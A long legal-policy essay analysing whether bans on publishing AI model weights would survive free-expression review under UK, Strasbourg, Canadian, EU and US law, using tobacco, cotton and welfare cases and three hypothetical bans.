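In 2009 the Treasury ordered the whole British financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court set the order aside by five votes to four. Any bank runs the risk that a customer will use it to finance nuclear work, and the Treasury had not explained why it singled out this one. Ministers had also given Parliament a different justification from the one they later used in court.

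A minister who ordered British companies to stop hosting Kimi K3 could face the same objections. If the stated reason was that users could remove the model's safeguards, the minister would have to explain why comparable French or American models remained available. The minority's view would help the government, since those four judges thought the Treasury should have a wide margin of judgment and could defend its order with reasons it had not given Parliament.

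The bank also won, by six votes to three, because the Treasury had not given it a chance to respond before making the order. The majority recognised an exception where consultation would be impractical or would defeat the order's purpose. That exception might well apply to an unreleased model, because a developer warned of a ban could publish the weights immediately. The exception would be much harder to justify for weights that had been online for months.

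### Why British judges avoid grading Parliament's debates

British courts have rejected the view that a decision violates human rights merely because it was badly reasoned. In *R (Begum) v. Denbigh High School* (2006), a school in Luton did not allow a pupil to wear a jilbab, a long, loose garment. The Court of Appeal ruled for her because the school had not considered the right questions about religious freedom. The House of Lords reversed that decision, saying that the practical outcome mattered and that a school could not be expected to reason like a judge.

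The House of Lords applied the same rule to freedom of expression in *Belfast City Council v. Miss Behavin' Ltd* (2007). The council had refused a licence for a sex shop without considering the owner's Article 10 rights. The refusal was still lawful because it was proportionate.

Good reasoning could still help a public authority. Lady Hale said in the Belfast case that a court would find it hard to upset a balance that the council had struck carefully. If the council had not tried to strike one, the court would have to do so itself, while still respecting local knowledge. An official who refused to license a model after comparing it with existing ones would therefore be in a stronger position than one who gave no thought to free expression, though both refusals might be lawful.

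Applying this to Parliament requires more care. In *R (SC) v. Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021), two mothers and their children challenged a law that limited a welfare payment to two children per family. The UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Lord Reed explained that judges may use parliamentary material to learn a law's purpose and likely effects, and to establish that Parliament considered an issue. But they must not judge a law's proportionality by the quality of the reasons that ministers or other members gave in debate.

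Lord Reed wanted to keep the courts from interfering with Parliament. He pointed out that a minister does not speak for Parliament as a whole, which expresses its will only through legislation. According to Double Aspect's *The UK Way* (2021), he told courts to avoid assessing the "adequacy or cogency" of Parliament's consideration.

Suppose members of Parliament spent ten minutes discussing whether testing could replace a ban on releasing model weights. A British judge could note that they had considered the alternative, but could not count the superficial discussion against the government. The European Court of Human Rights has said that the quality of parliamentary review matters, so its judges could also ask whether ten minutes was enough.

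A challenger in Britain would do better to attack the evidence for a ban than Parliament's debate on it. The Supreme Court reviewed the welfare limit leniently because the limit concerned social and economic policy, but courts need not take that approach to a restriction on expression. British judges must also assess proportionality for themselves. Solicitors Journal's *R (LMN and EFG) v Work and Pensions Secretary* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal did so when two survivors of abuse challenged the exceptions to a later version of the limit. They lost, and the limit had been repealed by then.

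### What happens after a challenger wins

A British court cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. *Mechanisms of Constitutional Review* (Reed, 2026), a paper by the Supreme Court's president, explains that the court must first try to interpret the Act compatibly with Convention rights, even if this means departing from the ordinary meaning of the words. In 2004, for example, the House of Lords interpreted a housing law about people living together as husband and wife to include same-sex couples.

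A judge might similarly interpret a ban on "releasing" weights as not covering sharing them securely with other researchers. But the judge could not turn a flat ban into a licensing scheme. In 2007, a Scottish court refused to rewrite the prisoner voting law because letting some prisoners vote would have departed from a fundamental feature of the legislation and required the judges to choose among many possible policies.

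If a statute cannot be interpreted compatibly with Convention rights, a higher court can make a declaration of incompatibility. The statute stays in force, and the declaration does not bind the parties. A developer convicted of publishing weights could obtain a declaration and remain convicted, and publishing another model's weights would still be a crime until Parliament changed the law.

Reed writes that Parliament has "invariably" responded to declarations of incompatibility by amending the law. It did so within two years of a recent declaration about employers punishing striking workers. But after a Scottish court made a declaration about prisoner voting in 2007, Parliament never passed an Act to let convicted prisoners vote in general elections. A government that believed open weights might cause a catastrophe could also refuse to change the law.

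Courts have more power over other kinds of law. They can set aside ministerial orders, as in the Bank Mellat case. A law passed by the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislature has no effect if it violates Convention rights. The same ban could therefore remain in force if the British Parliament passed it but have no effect if the Scottish Parliament did.

A developer could also apply to the European Court of Human Rights. Hora did so without first asking a British court for a declaration of incompatibility. The government did not object, because the European Court has not accepted that such declarations are a reliable enough remedy, though its judges said they would have liked to have the British courts' views. Hora applied in January 2020 and got his judgment in September 2025. If a developer's case took that long, winning might establish a principle, but the model would be worthless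 by then.

### The argument over process-based review

European scholars have defended process-based review partly because judges know less than legislatures about technical subjects. Patricia Popelier, a Belgian constitutional lawyer, and Catherine Van de Heyning argued in 2013 that such review can make the proportionality test more demanding. Even if judges cannot tell whether a ban will work, they can check whether lawmakers gathered evidence, consulted the people affected and considered alternatives. In a case about model weights, they could ask whether Parliament had seen laboratory results or had relied on a company's press release.

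The Dutch human rights law specialist Janneke Gerards has examined how this kind of review suits a court that supervises many different countries. National authorities have the main responsibility for protecting rights, and the Strasbourg court can encourage them to take that responsibility seriously without imposing one answer on all of them. Britain might ban a class of models that Germany permits, and both could have defensible reasons. The Belgian human rights scholar Eva Brems has stressed fairness, arguing with Laurens Lavrysen in 2013 that people care whether an authority listened to them as well as whether they won. An independent developer would have more reason to accept a ban if Parliament had heard its objections.

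Critics answer that careful parliamentary debate does not make an unjustified restriction acceptable. The dissenters in *Animal Defenders* feared that deference to legislatures would bring back the absolute parliamentary sovereignty that the Convention was meant to limit. A large majority can also be poor evidence that a parliament respected a minority's rights. The House of Commons voted overwhelmingly against letting prisoners vote, but prisoners could not vote for its members, and neither can foreign AI developers.

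The judgment on prostitution attracted similar criticism. A post on Strasbourg Observers objected to how the court had reviewed the legislative process, and Verfassungsblog's *Sex Work Can't Buy Human Rights* (2024) accused the judges of "intersectional blindness", meaning that they overlooked how several kinds of disadvantage combine. A court that only counts hearings will not notice if a parliament listened to the people a law will affect and then disregarded them.

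Committees in European parliaments, like those in Congress, might produce longer records without thinking any harder. Judges could guard against this by asking what a consultation changed, or whether the government's explanation addressed the best contrary evidence. They would then be examining the substance of the decision again, which Popelier's version of the test partly encourages.

The criticism is stronger when courts let a good process excuse a weak justification than when they count a bad process against the state. If Parliament never considered whether a ban was necessary, a court has no parliamentary judgment to defer to and must assess the evidence itself. When Parliament has considered the question, judges can learn from the record without assuming that Parliament was right. A committee's finding that testers could not reliably detect a particular danger in AI models would deserve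 more deference than a unanimous vote for the ban, provided the finding still held for current models when the case reached court.

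## How Canadian and European Union courts check the legislature's evidence

Canada's Supreme Court struck down most of the country's first law against tobacco advertising but upheld the second, for which the government had produced far more evidence. The two cases therefore offer a rare test of whether better lawmaking can make a restriction on expression survive review. The European Union's Court of Justice has annulled legislation because the institutions that passed it could not show that they had considered the relevant facts. Neither court appears to have ruled on AI model weights.

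### Expression and the *Oakes* test in Canada

Section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects freedom of "thought, belief, opinion and expression". The Supreme Court of Canada reads it broadly. In *Irwin Toy v. Quebec* (1989), a case about advertising to children, the Court held that an activity is expressive if it attempts to convey a meaning. For example, parking a car could qualify if the driver did it as a protest.

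Under *Irwin Toy*, if Parliament's purpose was to prevent physical harm and not to control what people say, someone challenging the law must show that the restricted activity serves the search for truth, democratic participation or self-fulfilment. A university laboratory that posts weights so that others can check its results would probably meet this test, but a company that supplies weights as a working product would find it harder.

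Most Canadian cases about expression depend on section 1 of the Charter, which allows reasonable limits that can be "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". The test comes from *R. v. Oakes* (1986), which concerned a law presuming that anyone caught with illegal drugs meant to sell them. The government must first prove that the law has a pressing and substantial aim. It must then show that the restriction is rationally connected to that aim, impairs the right as little as reasonably possible, and does enough good to outweigh the harm to the right.

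The government must prove all this on the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. It does not need scientific certainty, and judges may draw on logic and common sense where science cannot settle a question. Canadian courts apply *Oakes* to every limit on expression instead of choosing between levels of scrutiny as American courts do. They apply it less strictly when the problem is complex or the expression has little value.

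### The tobacco law that failed

The Tobacco Products Control Act of 1988 banned all tobacco advertising in Canadian media. It also banned cigarette trademarks on other goods and required health warnings that did not name their author. Foreign magazines could still carry tobacco advertisements, and the government estimated that 65% of the Canadian magazine market would contain them.

The Supreme Court of Canada struck down a federal ban on tobacco advertising by five votes to four in *RJR-MacDonald Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1995). Justice Beverley McLachlin accepted that advertisements linking cigarettes to an attractive way of life probably encourage smoking. One company's market research had discussed "expanding the market". But nobody had shown that purely informative advertisements, such as a comparison of tar levels, encouraged smoking. She wrote that a complete ban could stand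 only if the government proved that nothing less would achieve its aim. The government had offered no evidence comparing a full ban with a partial one.

Officials had studied alternatives to a total ban before Parliament passed the law, but the government withheld the results, along with about 500 other documents, under a statutory privilege. McLachlin found it hard not to infer that the results weakened the case for one. The health department itself had proposed milder rules.

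Justice Frank Iacobucci, also in the majority, asked whether the legislature had "turned its mind" to less restrictive options. He thought Parliament had to choose a partial ban if the evidence did not show whether it would work as well as a total one. He allowed that proof for a total ban might exist, but it was not in the record. Justice Gérard La Forest, dissenting, would have left the choice to Parliament because smoking was a complicated social problem and advertising a deadly product for profit deserved little protection.

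### The tobacco law that survived

Parliament's replacement, the Tobacco Act of 1997, let companies advertise facts and brand characteristics where the audience was mostly adult, for example in publications with at least 85% adult readers. It banned lifestyle advertising and any advertising that could appeal particularly to young people. The government had consulted the public extensively and considered several alternatives before choosing this approach.

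All nine judges upheld the new law in *Canada (Attorney General) v. JTI-Macdonald Corp* (2007). McLachlin, by then Chief Justice, wrote that the government had presented "detailed and copious evidence". The trial judge had found that the industry deliberately aimed its advertising at teenagers. Canada had also ratified a World Health Organization treaty that called for a comprehensive ban on tobacco promotion, subject to each country's constitution.

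The companies complained that the Act stopped them from publishing scientific research they had paid for. McLachlin said that such a ban would be difficult to justify, because publishing research is valuable expression and Parliament could target deceptive studies specifically. She avoided the problem by interpreting the Act to cover only commercial promotion aimed at consumers. A university laboratory could cite this part of the judgment to argue that an ambiguous ban on "releasing" weights does not cover exchanges between researchers, and a judge might agree. If the statute plainly covered those exchanges, the judge would have to decide whether the government had justified the ban.

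### How much the better evidence mattered

Both the wording of the law and the evidence for it changed between the two cases, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the outcome. McLachlin warned that the two laws defined their main terms differently, so direct comparisons were inconclusive. Parliament never re-enacted the total ban with better evidence. The new advertising rules had an obvious advantage because they allowed the kind of advertisement that nobody had shown to be harmful.

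The rules on sponsorship are better evidence that the record mattered. The 1988 Act had let tobacco companies promote sporting and cultural events under their corporate names. The 1997 Act prohibited this, and the Court upheld the stricter rule because the evidence showed companies turning to sponsorship as other kinds of advertising became unavailable. The Court also let the government enlarge the warnings from 33% to 50% of the main surfaces of a packet, relying on evidence that bigger warnings may work better. But it had not rejected either measure on its merits in 1995. It had struck down the old warnings because companies could not attribute them to the government, which the new regulations allowed.

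McLachlin said that Parliament's response to the Court's earlier criticism counted neither for nor against deference. The two cases show that good evidence can justify a strict rule, but they do not show that it would have saved the total ban.

Canadian governments can sometimes act on a danger they cannot fully prove. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court upheld limits on election spending by groups other than parties and candidates, accepting a "reasoned apprehension" of harm because the social science was inconclusive. A government defending a weights ban would rely on *Harper*, since the catastrophe it feared would not have happened yet. But the cap in *Harper* still let groups spend up to $150,000 nationally on election advertising, whereas a flat ban would leave a developer no lawful way to publish the weights.

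### Rights under the EU Charter

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU institutions, and national governments when they implement EU law. Article 11 protects the freedom to receive and impart information. It has at least the same scope as Article 10 of the European Convention, so the Strasbourg cases are also relevant. Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business, but only in accordance with EU and national law, which lets governments regulate it extensively.

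Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that scientific research be "free of constraint" and that academic freedom be respected. The Court of Justice relied on it in 2020 in ruling against a Hungarian law that had pushed the Central European University to move its teaching from Budapest to Vienna. A laboratory forbidden to publish a model could argue that the ban interferes with research, whether or not weights are a form of expression. A company that releases weights to win customers would have to rely mainly on Articles 11 and 16, which protect freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business.

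Under Article 52(1), a law may limit these rights only if it respects their essence, genuinely serves a recognised public interest, and is necessary and proportionate.

Private parties can rarely ask the Court of Justice directly to annul EU legislation. A developer would normally challenge a ban in a national court, which could ask the Court of Justice whether the ban is valid. Member states can bring a case directly, as Spain did in the most useful precedent on legislative evidence.

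### When the EU institutions ignored relevant facts

In 2004 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reformed EU subsidies for cotton. It tied 35% of the aid to growing the crop and paid the rest regardless of what farmers planted. The reform was meant to keep cotton profitable enough to grow. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had studied the likely effects of a similar reform for tobacco but not for cotton. The Council relied instead on a table comparing the profitability of several crops.

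The table left out the labour of farmers, their families and their permanent workers. The Commission put the cost of production at €1,045 a hectare. Spain included the missing labour and calculated a cost of at least €1,861.81, more than the €1,789 that the Commission expected a farmer to receive from the crop and the cotton subsidy.

The Court of Justice annulled an EU cotton scheme in *Kingdom of Spain v Council of the European Union* (2006), even though it reviews farm policy leniently. It normally intervenes only if a measure is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim, and it accepts predictions that were not clearly wrong on the information available at the time. But the institutions must show that they actually exercised their discretion by taking all the relevant facts into account. The Court found that the institutions had ignored labour costs and the effect on local processing factories,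 without which nobody can grow cotton profitably, and it did not decide whose figures were right.

Suppose the EU banned open weights after comparing the risk of misuse with developers' lost profits. A challenger could argue that the EU had failed to consider researchers who cannot do their work through a hosted service, or whether Europeans could still download equivalent models from China. Under the cotton judgment, the challenger would have to prove only that the institutions had overlooked something they plainly needed to consider, not that the ban did more harm than good.

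Winning on this ground may achieve little in practice. The Court left the cotton scheme in force until the Council adopted a new one. Three cotton-processing companies later sought compensation but failed because they had not shown that the Council's mistake caused their losses, according to a press release from the European Court of Justice (2010).

### How far the Court of Justice defers

The institutions did much better in *Vodafone* (2010), in which phone companies challenged EU caps on the cost of using a mobile abroad. The caps covered both the wholesale charges between networks and the prices customers paid for calls, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010). The average call had cost €1.15 a minute, more than five times the wholesale cost. The Commission had compared capping wholesale charges, retail charges or both. The Court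 upheld the caps, partly because they were temporary.

The Court reviews the legislature's choices more closely when a law intrudes on personal rights. *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010) concerned rules for publishing online the names of all recipients of EU farm aid and the amounts they received. The Court accepted that taxpayers had an interest in knowing how the EU spent their money, but it held the rules invalid for individuals because nothing showed that the institutions had considered less intrusive versions, such as naming only people who received large sums or received aid often. A ban on releasing weights would be vulnerable to the same objection if the legislature had not considered a testing rule instead.

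In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court explained that the legislature's discretion narrows depending on the right affected and how serious the interference is. An EU directive had required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years so that police could investigate serious crime. The Court reviewed the directive strictly and declared it invalid because it covered people with no connection to any crime and did not properly limit who could see the records. The Commission had prepared an impact assessment, but no study could have made up for such broad wording.

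Both cases were about privacy. A laboratory would argue that a ban on publishing research deserves the same strict review, while the EU would compare the ban to the roaming caps and call it ordinary product regulation. The Court has not had to choose between these views.

### What an impact assessment proves

An impact assessment is a study in which the European Commission compares the likely effects of several policies before it proposes a law. It can show that the institutions knew the relevant facts and considered alternatives, as it did in *Vodafone*. A court could still find that the assessment left out something important or that the law restricts a right too much.

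An EU law can survive judicial review even if the institutions adopted it without an impact assessment. In November 2015, days after gunmen killed 130 people in and around Paris, the Commission proposed tighter EU rules on firearms without carrying out an assessment. The Czech Republic challenged the resulting directive and lost in 2019, in *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council*. The Court held that the institutions had enough information from other studies and consultations, and that the form of that information did not matter. If the EU acted quickly against a dangerous new model, it could rely on published test results in the same way.

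The evidence need not be conclusive either. In *Afton Chemical* (2010), the Court upheld limits on a metallic fuel additive whose health effects were uncertain. It relied on the precautionary principle, which allows the EU to act before scientists have established the extent of a risk, provided the risk is more than hypothetical. It added that the Commission's impact assessment did not bind the European Parliament or the Council. Conflicting studies of open models would therefore be less of a problem for the EU than for an American government facing strict scrutiny. But restricting a fuel additive does not restrict expression or research, so the Court might demand more evidence for a weights ban.

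### What the Commission can already do to a model

The AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing weights, but the Commission can intervene afterwards. The rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce serious risks. Under Article 93, it can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

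The Commission used its investigative powers within a month. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. When a journalist asked on 11 September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman replied that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

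The EU AI Act gives developers of open models only limited relief. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), some need not supply the usual technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act as adopted presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold in the American bills. Developers of these models must also test for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, even if they publish the weights.

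Article 93 is directed at providers. The Commission could order a provider to take down its own files, but it is less clear who would be responsible for copies that other people had uploaded.

The EU amended the AI Act by Regulation 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026 according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but rolled back nothing already in force. The duties on general-purpose models therefore remain.

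The amendment also added a prohibition that may affect some open models. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, and was due to apply from 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An open-source licence is no defence to the Act's prohibitions. But under the Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system, so someone who posted only the weights of an image generator could argue that this was not yet a system.

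A provider could challenge a recall directly in the EU's General Court, because the order would be addressed to it, and the judges would examine the Commission's evidence about that model. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision about import duty on an electron microscope, partly because the experts the Commission consulted lacked the necessary technical knowledge. It also objected that the university had no chance to put its case. A provider could raise similar complaints about a rushed or poorly staffed evaluation.

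### What each court would ask of a weights ban

If a Canadian judge accepted that releasing weights was expression, the government would have to show why a partial ban would not work. It would need evidence comparing a flat ban with compulsory testing, or with a ban on only the models that fail testing. If officials had tested models and kept the results secret, the judge might infer, as McLachlin did, that the results did not help the government. Officials would have a better reason than the tobacco regulators had to withhold dangerous details, but that reason would not justify withholding the test scores.

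The Court of Justice would first have to decide how much discretion the EU legislature had. It would probably allow wide discretion for a law that mainly affected commercial releases, and less for one that stopped universities from publishing research. Even with wide discretion, the legislature would have to produce the facts it had relied on. It would struggle to defend the law if it had never considered whether similar models were already available or how the ban would affect research.

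Evidence that emerges after a ban is passed would matter more in Canada than in the European Union. The Supreme Court of Canada assessed the 1997 tobacco law on the evidence presented at trial, including what scientists had learned since 1995. If Parliament banned the release of weights in 2027, a court might therefore consider evidence about the models of 2029. The Court of Justice of the European Union generally judges a law on what the EU institutions knew when they adopted it, so it could uphold a ban whose factual basis no longer held. However, in *Agrarproduktion Staebelow*, a 2006 case about mad cow disease, it said that the institutions must revise a measure if new knowledge shows that a milder one would contain the risk.

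Canada's Parliament, unlike the EU legislature, can declare under section 33 of the Canadian Charter that a law will operate despite section 2(b), for up to five years at a time. A weights ban with such a declaration could stay in force even if the government had no evidence that would satisfy *Oakes*.

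## Three hypothetical bans taken through the tests

Consider three invented laws, each of which resembles a real proposal.

The compute ban is a state law with a maximum sentence of five years. Its main clause reads: "Anyone who knowingly publishes the weights of an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where people in this state can download them, commits a crime." According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework used the same threshold to identify "controlled models". A state law is realistic. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress after the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats took full control of six more states.

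The weapons-test ban is an Act of Congress: "No person may publish the weights of an AI model that fails the test in Schedule 1." Testers first remove the model's safeguards. Volunteers with basic laboratory training then attempt harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a mass-casualty weapon, some using the model and others using only the internet. The model fails if it at least doubles the success rate. Developers must have large models tested at an approved laboratory, but they don't need an official's permission to publish one that passes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a real draft with a similar aim.

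The licensing law is also an Act of Congress. It requires anyone who wants to publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to get a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary may refuse a licence if publication "would endanger the public", and the Act sets no deadline for the decision.

### Two records and twenty models

Each law could have a thin or a full legislative record. With the thin record, legislators pass the law four days after an alarming incident, without hearings or findings. Bills can appear quickly after an incident. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes one that House members unveiled in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. Passing one within days would be much more unusual.

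In the version with a full record, legislators hold hearings for a year, publish test results for every model the law would affect and explain why they rejected milder measures. The law expires after two years unless they renew it. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an AI transparency bill is a partial example of such a record. It sets out business groups' opposition and describes amendments that drew on a working group's report and spared smaller start-ups.

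To build a full record, Congress would also have to answer the ban's opponents. In July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations argued that outside researchers find flaws in open models and that a ban would drive innovation overseas, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. Congress would need to consider alternatives too, such as the proposal in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* that American laboratories release open models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation.

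The expiry date is part of the law, not of its record. A House draft from June 2026 had a similar provision that would end its transparency and auditing rules after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Suppose developers want to publish 20 models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Seventeen pass the weapons test, and three, called Ash, Birch and Cedar, fail it. Two foreign models as dangerous as Ash and Birch are already online, but nothing available to the public is as dangerous as Cedar.

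The total of 20 is plausible but probably high. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80, and developers will keep many of them closed. The test results are not based on any such projection.

The first four rows of the table assume that the court treats publishing weights as speech. High confidence means the leading cases clearly support the prediction. Moderate confidence means they support it but differ from the hypothetical ban in some important way, and low confidence means a judge could reasonably decide either way.

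| Law and test | Thin record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ban, intermediate scrutiny | Challenger probably wins. The law blocks 17 models that pass the weapons test, and the state never considered testing. Moderate to high confidence. | Challenger probably wins. The state's own results show that testing would free 17 models. Moderate confidence. |
| Weapons-test ban, intermediate scrutiny | Uncertain for Cedar; challenger probably wins for Ash and Birch. Nobody has shown that milder measures would fail. Low confidence. | Government probably wins for Cedar, because the law fits a proven danger. Moderate confidence. Uncertain for Ash and Birch, because equivalents are online. Low confidence. |
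| Weapons-test ban, strict scrutiny | Challenger probably wins. The government bears the risk of weak evidence. Moderate confidence. | Uncertain for Cedar; challenger probably wins for Ash and Birch. The Supreme Court has rarely upheld a law under this test. Low confidence. |
| Licensing law, rules on prior restraint | Challenger probably wins. Officials could delay a decision indefinitely. High confidence. | Challenger probably wins. Hearings do not limit the officials' discretion. Moderate to high confidence. |
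| Weapons-test ban, if weights are not speech | Government wins. Congress needs only a conceivable reason. High confidence. | Government wins for the same reason. High confidence. |
| Weapons-test ban, Article 10 | Uncertain. The ban is narrow, but parliament never weighed its necessity. Low confidence. | Government probably wins for Cedar, because the court would give weight to parliament's work. Moderate confidence. Uncertain for Ash and Birch. Low confidence. |

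### Who would sue, and whether they are speaking

Only a rich developer can train a model above 10^26 operations, so the obvious plaintiff against the compute ban is a company. Elon Musk confirmed in February 2026 that xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so releasing its weights would be a crime under the compute ban. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so releasing its weights would be legal.

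People who host or modify someone else's model may not know how much computation went into it. When developers keep the details secret, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the figure from a model's benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The compute ban punishes only people who "knowingly" publish a covered model, which protects a careful website but makes the law hard to enforce against anyone except the original developer.

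The developers of Ash, Birch and Cedar could all challenge the weapons-test ban because it clearly forbids them to publish. Ash's developer has a better case than Cedar's because a model as dangerous as Ash is already online. Any of the 20 developers could challenge the licensing law without first applying for a licence, because the law gives officials so much discretion. A developer whose model had passed the weapons test would be an especially sympathetic plaintiff.

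Each developer would still have to show that publishing its weights is speech. Suppose Ash's developer alleges in its complaint that it plans to release the model with a scientific paper, and names research groups that need the weights to check the paper's results. The complaint would have a reasonable chance of surviving a motion to dismiss in the Third Circuit. The government would compare Ash to malicious software, since Krause observed in the gun-file case that laws against distributing viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional. But the research groups would download Ash to study it, whereas people download ransomware mainly to extort money.

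The quality of the legislative record does not determine whether weights are speech. A full record might even help the challenger, because scientists would probably testify at the hearings about what they learn from open weights.

### The compute ban

A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to the compute ban under *O'Brien*, because the threshold does not depend on what a model outputs.

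A developer could not win just by proving that its own model was harmless, because under *Ward* the court considers how well a rule fits the overall problem, not one person's case. But the overall fit is poor in this example, because the ban blocks 20 releases to stop three dangerous ones, and only Cedar would give the public a capability it does not already have.

The ban would also miss some capable models. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) reports that independent measures placed Kimi K3 within one generation of the leading American models, yet it probably falls below the threshold. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on Hugging Face lists about 104 billion active weights per token, out of 2.8 trillion in total. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token, so reaching 10^26 operations would require about 160 trillion tokens. Another recent model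 used about 12.5 trillion, according to *Motif 3* (2026). Later stages of training add operations, but they would have to be enormous to close that gap. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) notes more generally that compute thresholds may become less relevant to regulators' goals as training becomes more efficient.

If the legislative record were thin, the state's lawyers could still gather evidence for trial, but they could not show that legislators had seriously considered testing instead of a ban. After *McCullen*, that is a major weakness.

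A full record would correct that omission, but once the state had published test results for all 20 models, the challenger could use them to prove that a narrower law was practical. The state's best answer would be that a threshold provides a margin of safety, because the weapons test does not cover hacking or unforeseen dangers. A judge might accept this if the hearings had produced evidence that large models often have dangerous abilities that tests miss. Without such evidence, a general fear of the unknown would hardly justify blocking 17 models. The expiry date would not help the state much either, since a model can lose most of its value in two years.

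The compute ban also faces objections that an Act of Congress would not. It covers any website that people in the state can reach, so a developer could argue that the state is regulating publication everywhere. The ban would probably be invalid if Congress enacted a broad freeze on state laws about AI development, like the one in the June 2026 House draft. If legislators passed the ban by attaching it to an unrelated bill, it could also be challenged under some state constitutions.

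### The weapons-test ban

The weapons-test ban fits the danger much better because it does not cover the 17 other models. Its main legal weakness is that a court might follow *Humanitarian Law Project* rather than *Corley* and apply strict scrutiny. The legislative record would affect that choice only if the hearings showed hostility to particular ideas.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the outcome could depend on whether the record is full or thin. Even with the thin record, the government would have some evidence, because the test would show that Cedar at least doubled the volunteers' success rate. But the tasks were harmless, and Congress would have no evidence that success at them predicts success at making a weapon. Congress also would not have asked whether screening DNA orders would work just as well against biological weapons. The government could try to fill these gaps at trial, and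 the result for Cedar would be hard to predict.

Congress could fill the gaps before the vote through the hearings that produce the full record. Suppose weapons experts confirmed that the volunteers had overcome the steps where beginners usually fail, and testers showed that Cedar could disguise orders for dangerous DNA. Suppose Congress also considered giving the weights only to selected researchers and explained why this would or would not work. The government would then probably win under *Turner*.

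Ash and Birch are harder because anyone can already download an equivalent. The government would need evidence that another such model would materially increase the danger, perhaps because the foreign models run only on expensive hardware. It could also cite *Ward* and ask the court to judge the law by all three failures together. Even then, the law would keep only one new level of danger from the public.

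Cedar may not remain the most dangerous open model for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of October 2026, open models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. If weapons-related ability spreads to open models at a similar rate, a foreign equivalent of Cedar could appear before the trial, and even the full record would then be out of date.

Under strict scrutiny, the ban would probably fail if the record were thin. With a full record, Cedar's case would depend largely on whether the judge deferred to Congress, as in *Humanitarian Law Project*, or demanded firmer proof, as in *Brown*. The government would have a compelling interest and direct evidence about the model, but it would have to explain why Congress had not let qualified researchers obtain the weights securely.

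A vagueness challenge would be weak because developers know their test results before publishing. They might object that having to wait for a test is itself a prior restraint. The government would compare the test to the age checks in *Paxton*, though a test that takes months burdens publishers much more than an age check burdens a website's visitors.

### The licensing law

The licensing law covers the same 20 models as the compute ban. It could in theory do less harm, because officials could approve the 17 that pass the weapons test. The constitutional problem is that the Act does not require officials to approve any model or even reply to applicants.

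If officials refuse licences because of what a model tells people, *Freedman* applies, and the Act lacks the safeguards that case requires. The Act would probably fail even the more lenient rule in *Thomas*, because "would endanger the public" is hardly a clear standard and a developer whose application is never decided has no refusal to appeal. The government could point out that federal law already lets people sue an agency for unreasonable delay, but such suits are slow, and the developer cannot publish the weights in the meantime.

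A full record would not solve this problem. Even if Congress proved beyond doubt that Cedar is dangerous, an official could still leave the applications for the 17 other models unanswered for years.

The hearings might help in one way. In the case about seized photographs, the Supreme Court read time limits into a customs statute that had none, partly because the debates showed that Congress had wanted prompt action. A judge might do the same if the hearings on the licensing law showed that legislators expected a decision within, say, 60 days. But the judge would also have to supply clearer grounds for refusing a licence, which would come close to rewriting the Act.

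### If publishing weights is not speech

If Ash's developer cannot show that publishing the weights communicates anything, the weapons-test ban faces only rational basis review, and the government wins on either record. Under *Beach Communications*, it does not matter that nobody held a hearing or that foreign equivalents of Ash are online. The difference between four days and a year of work does not matter either, though it might have decided the case under intermediate scrutiny.

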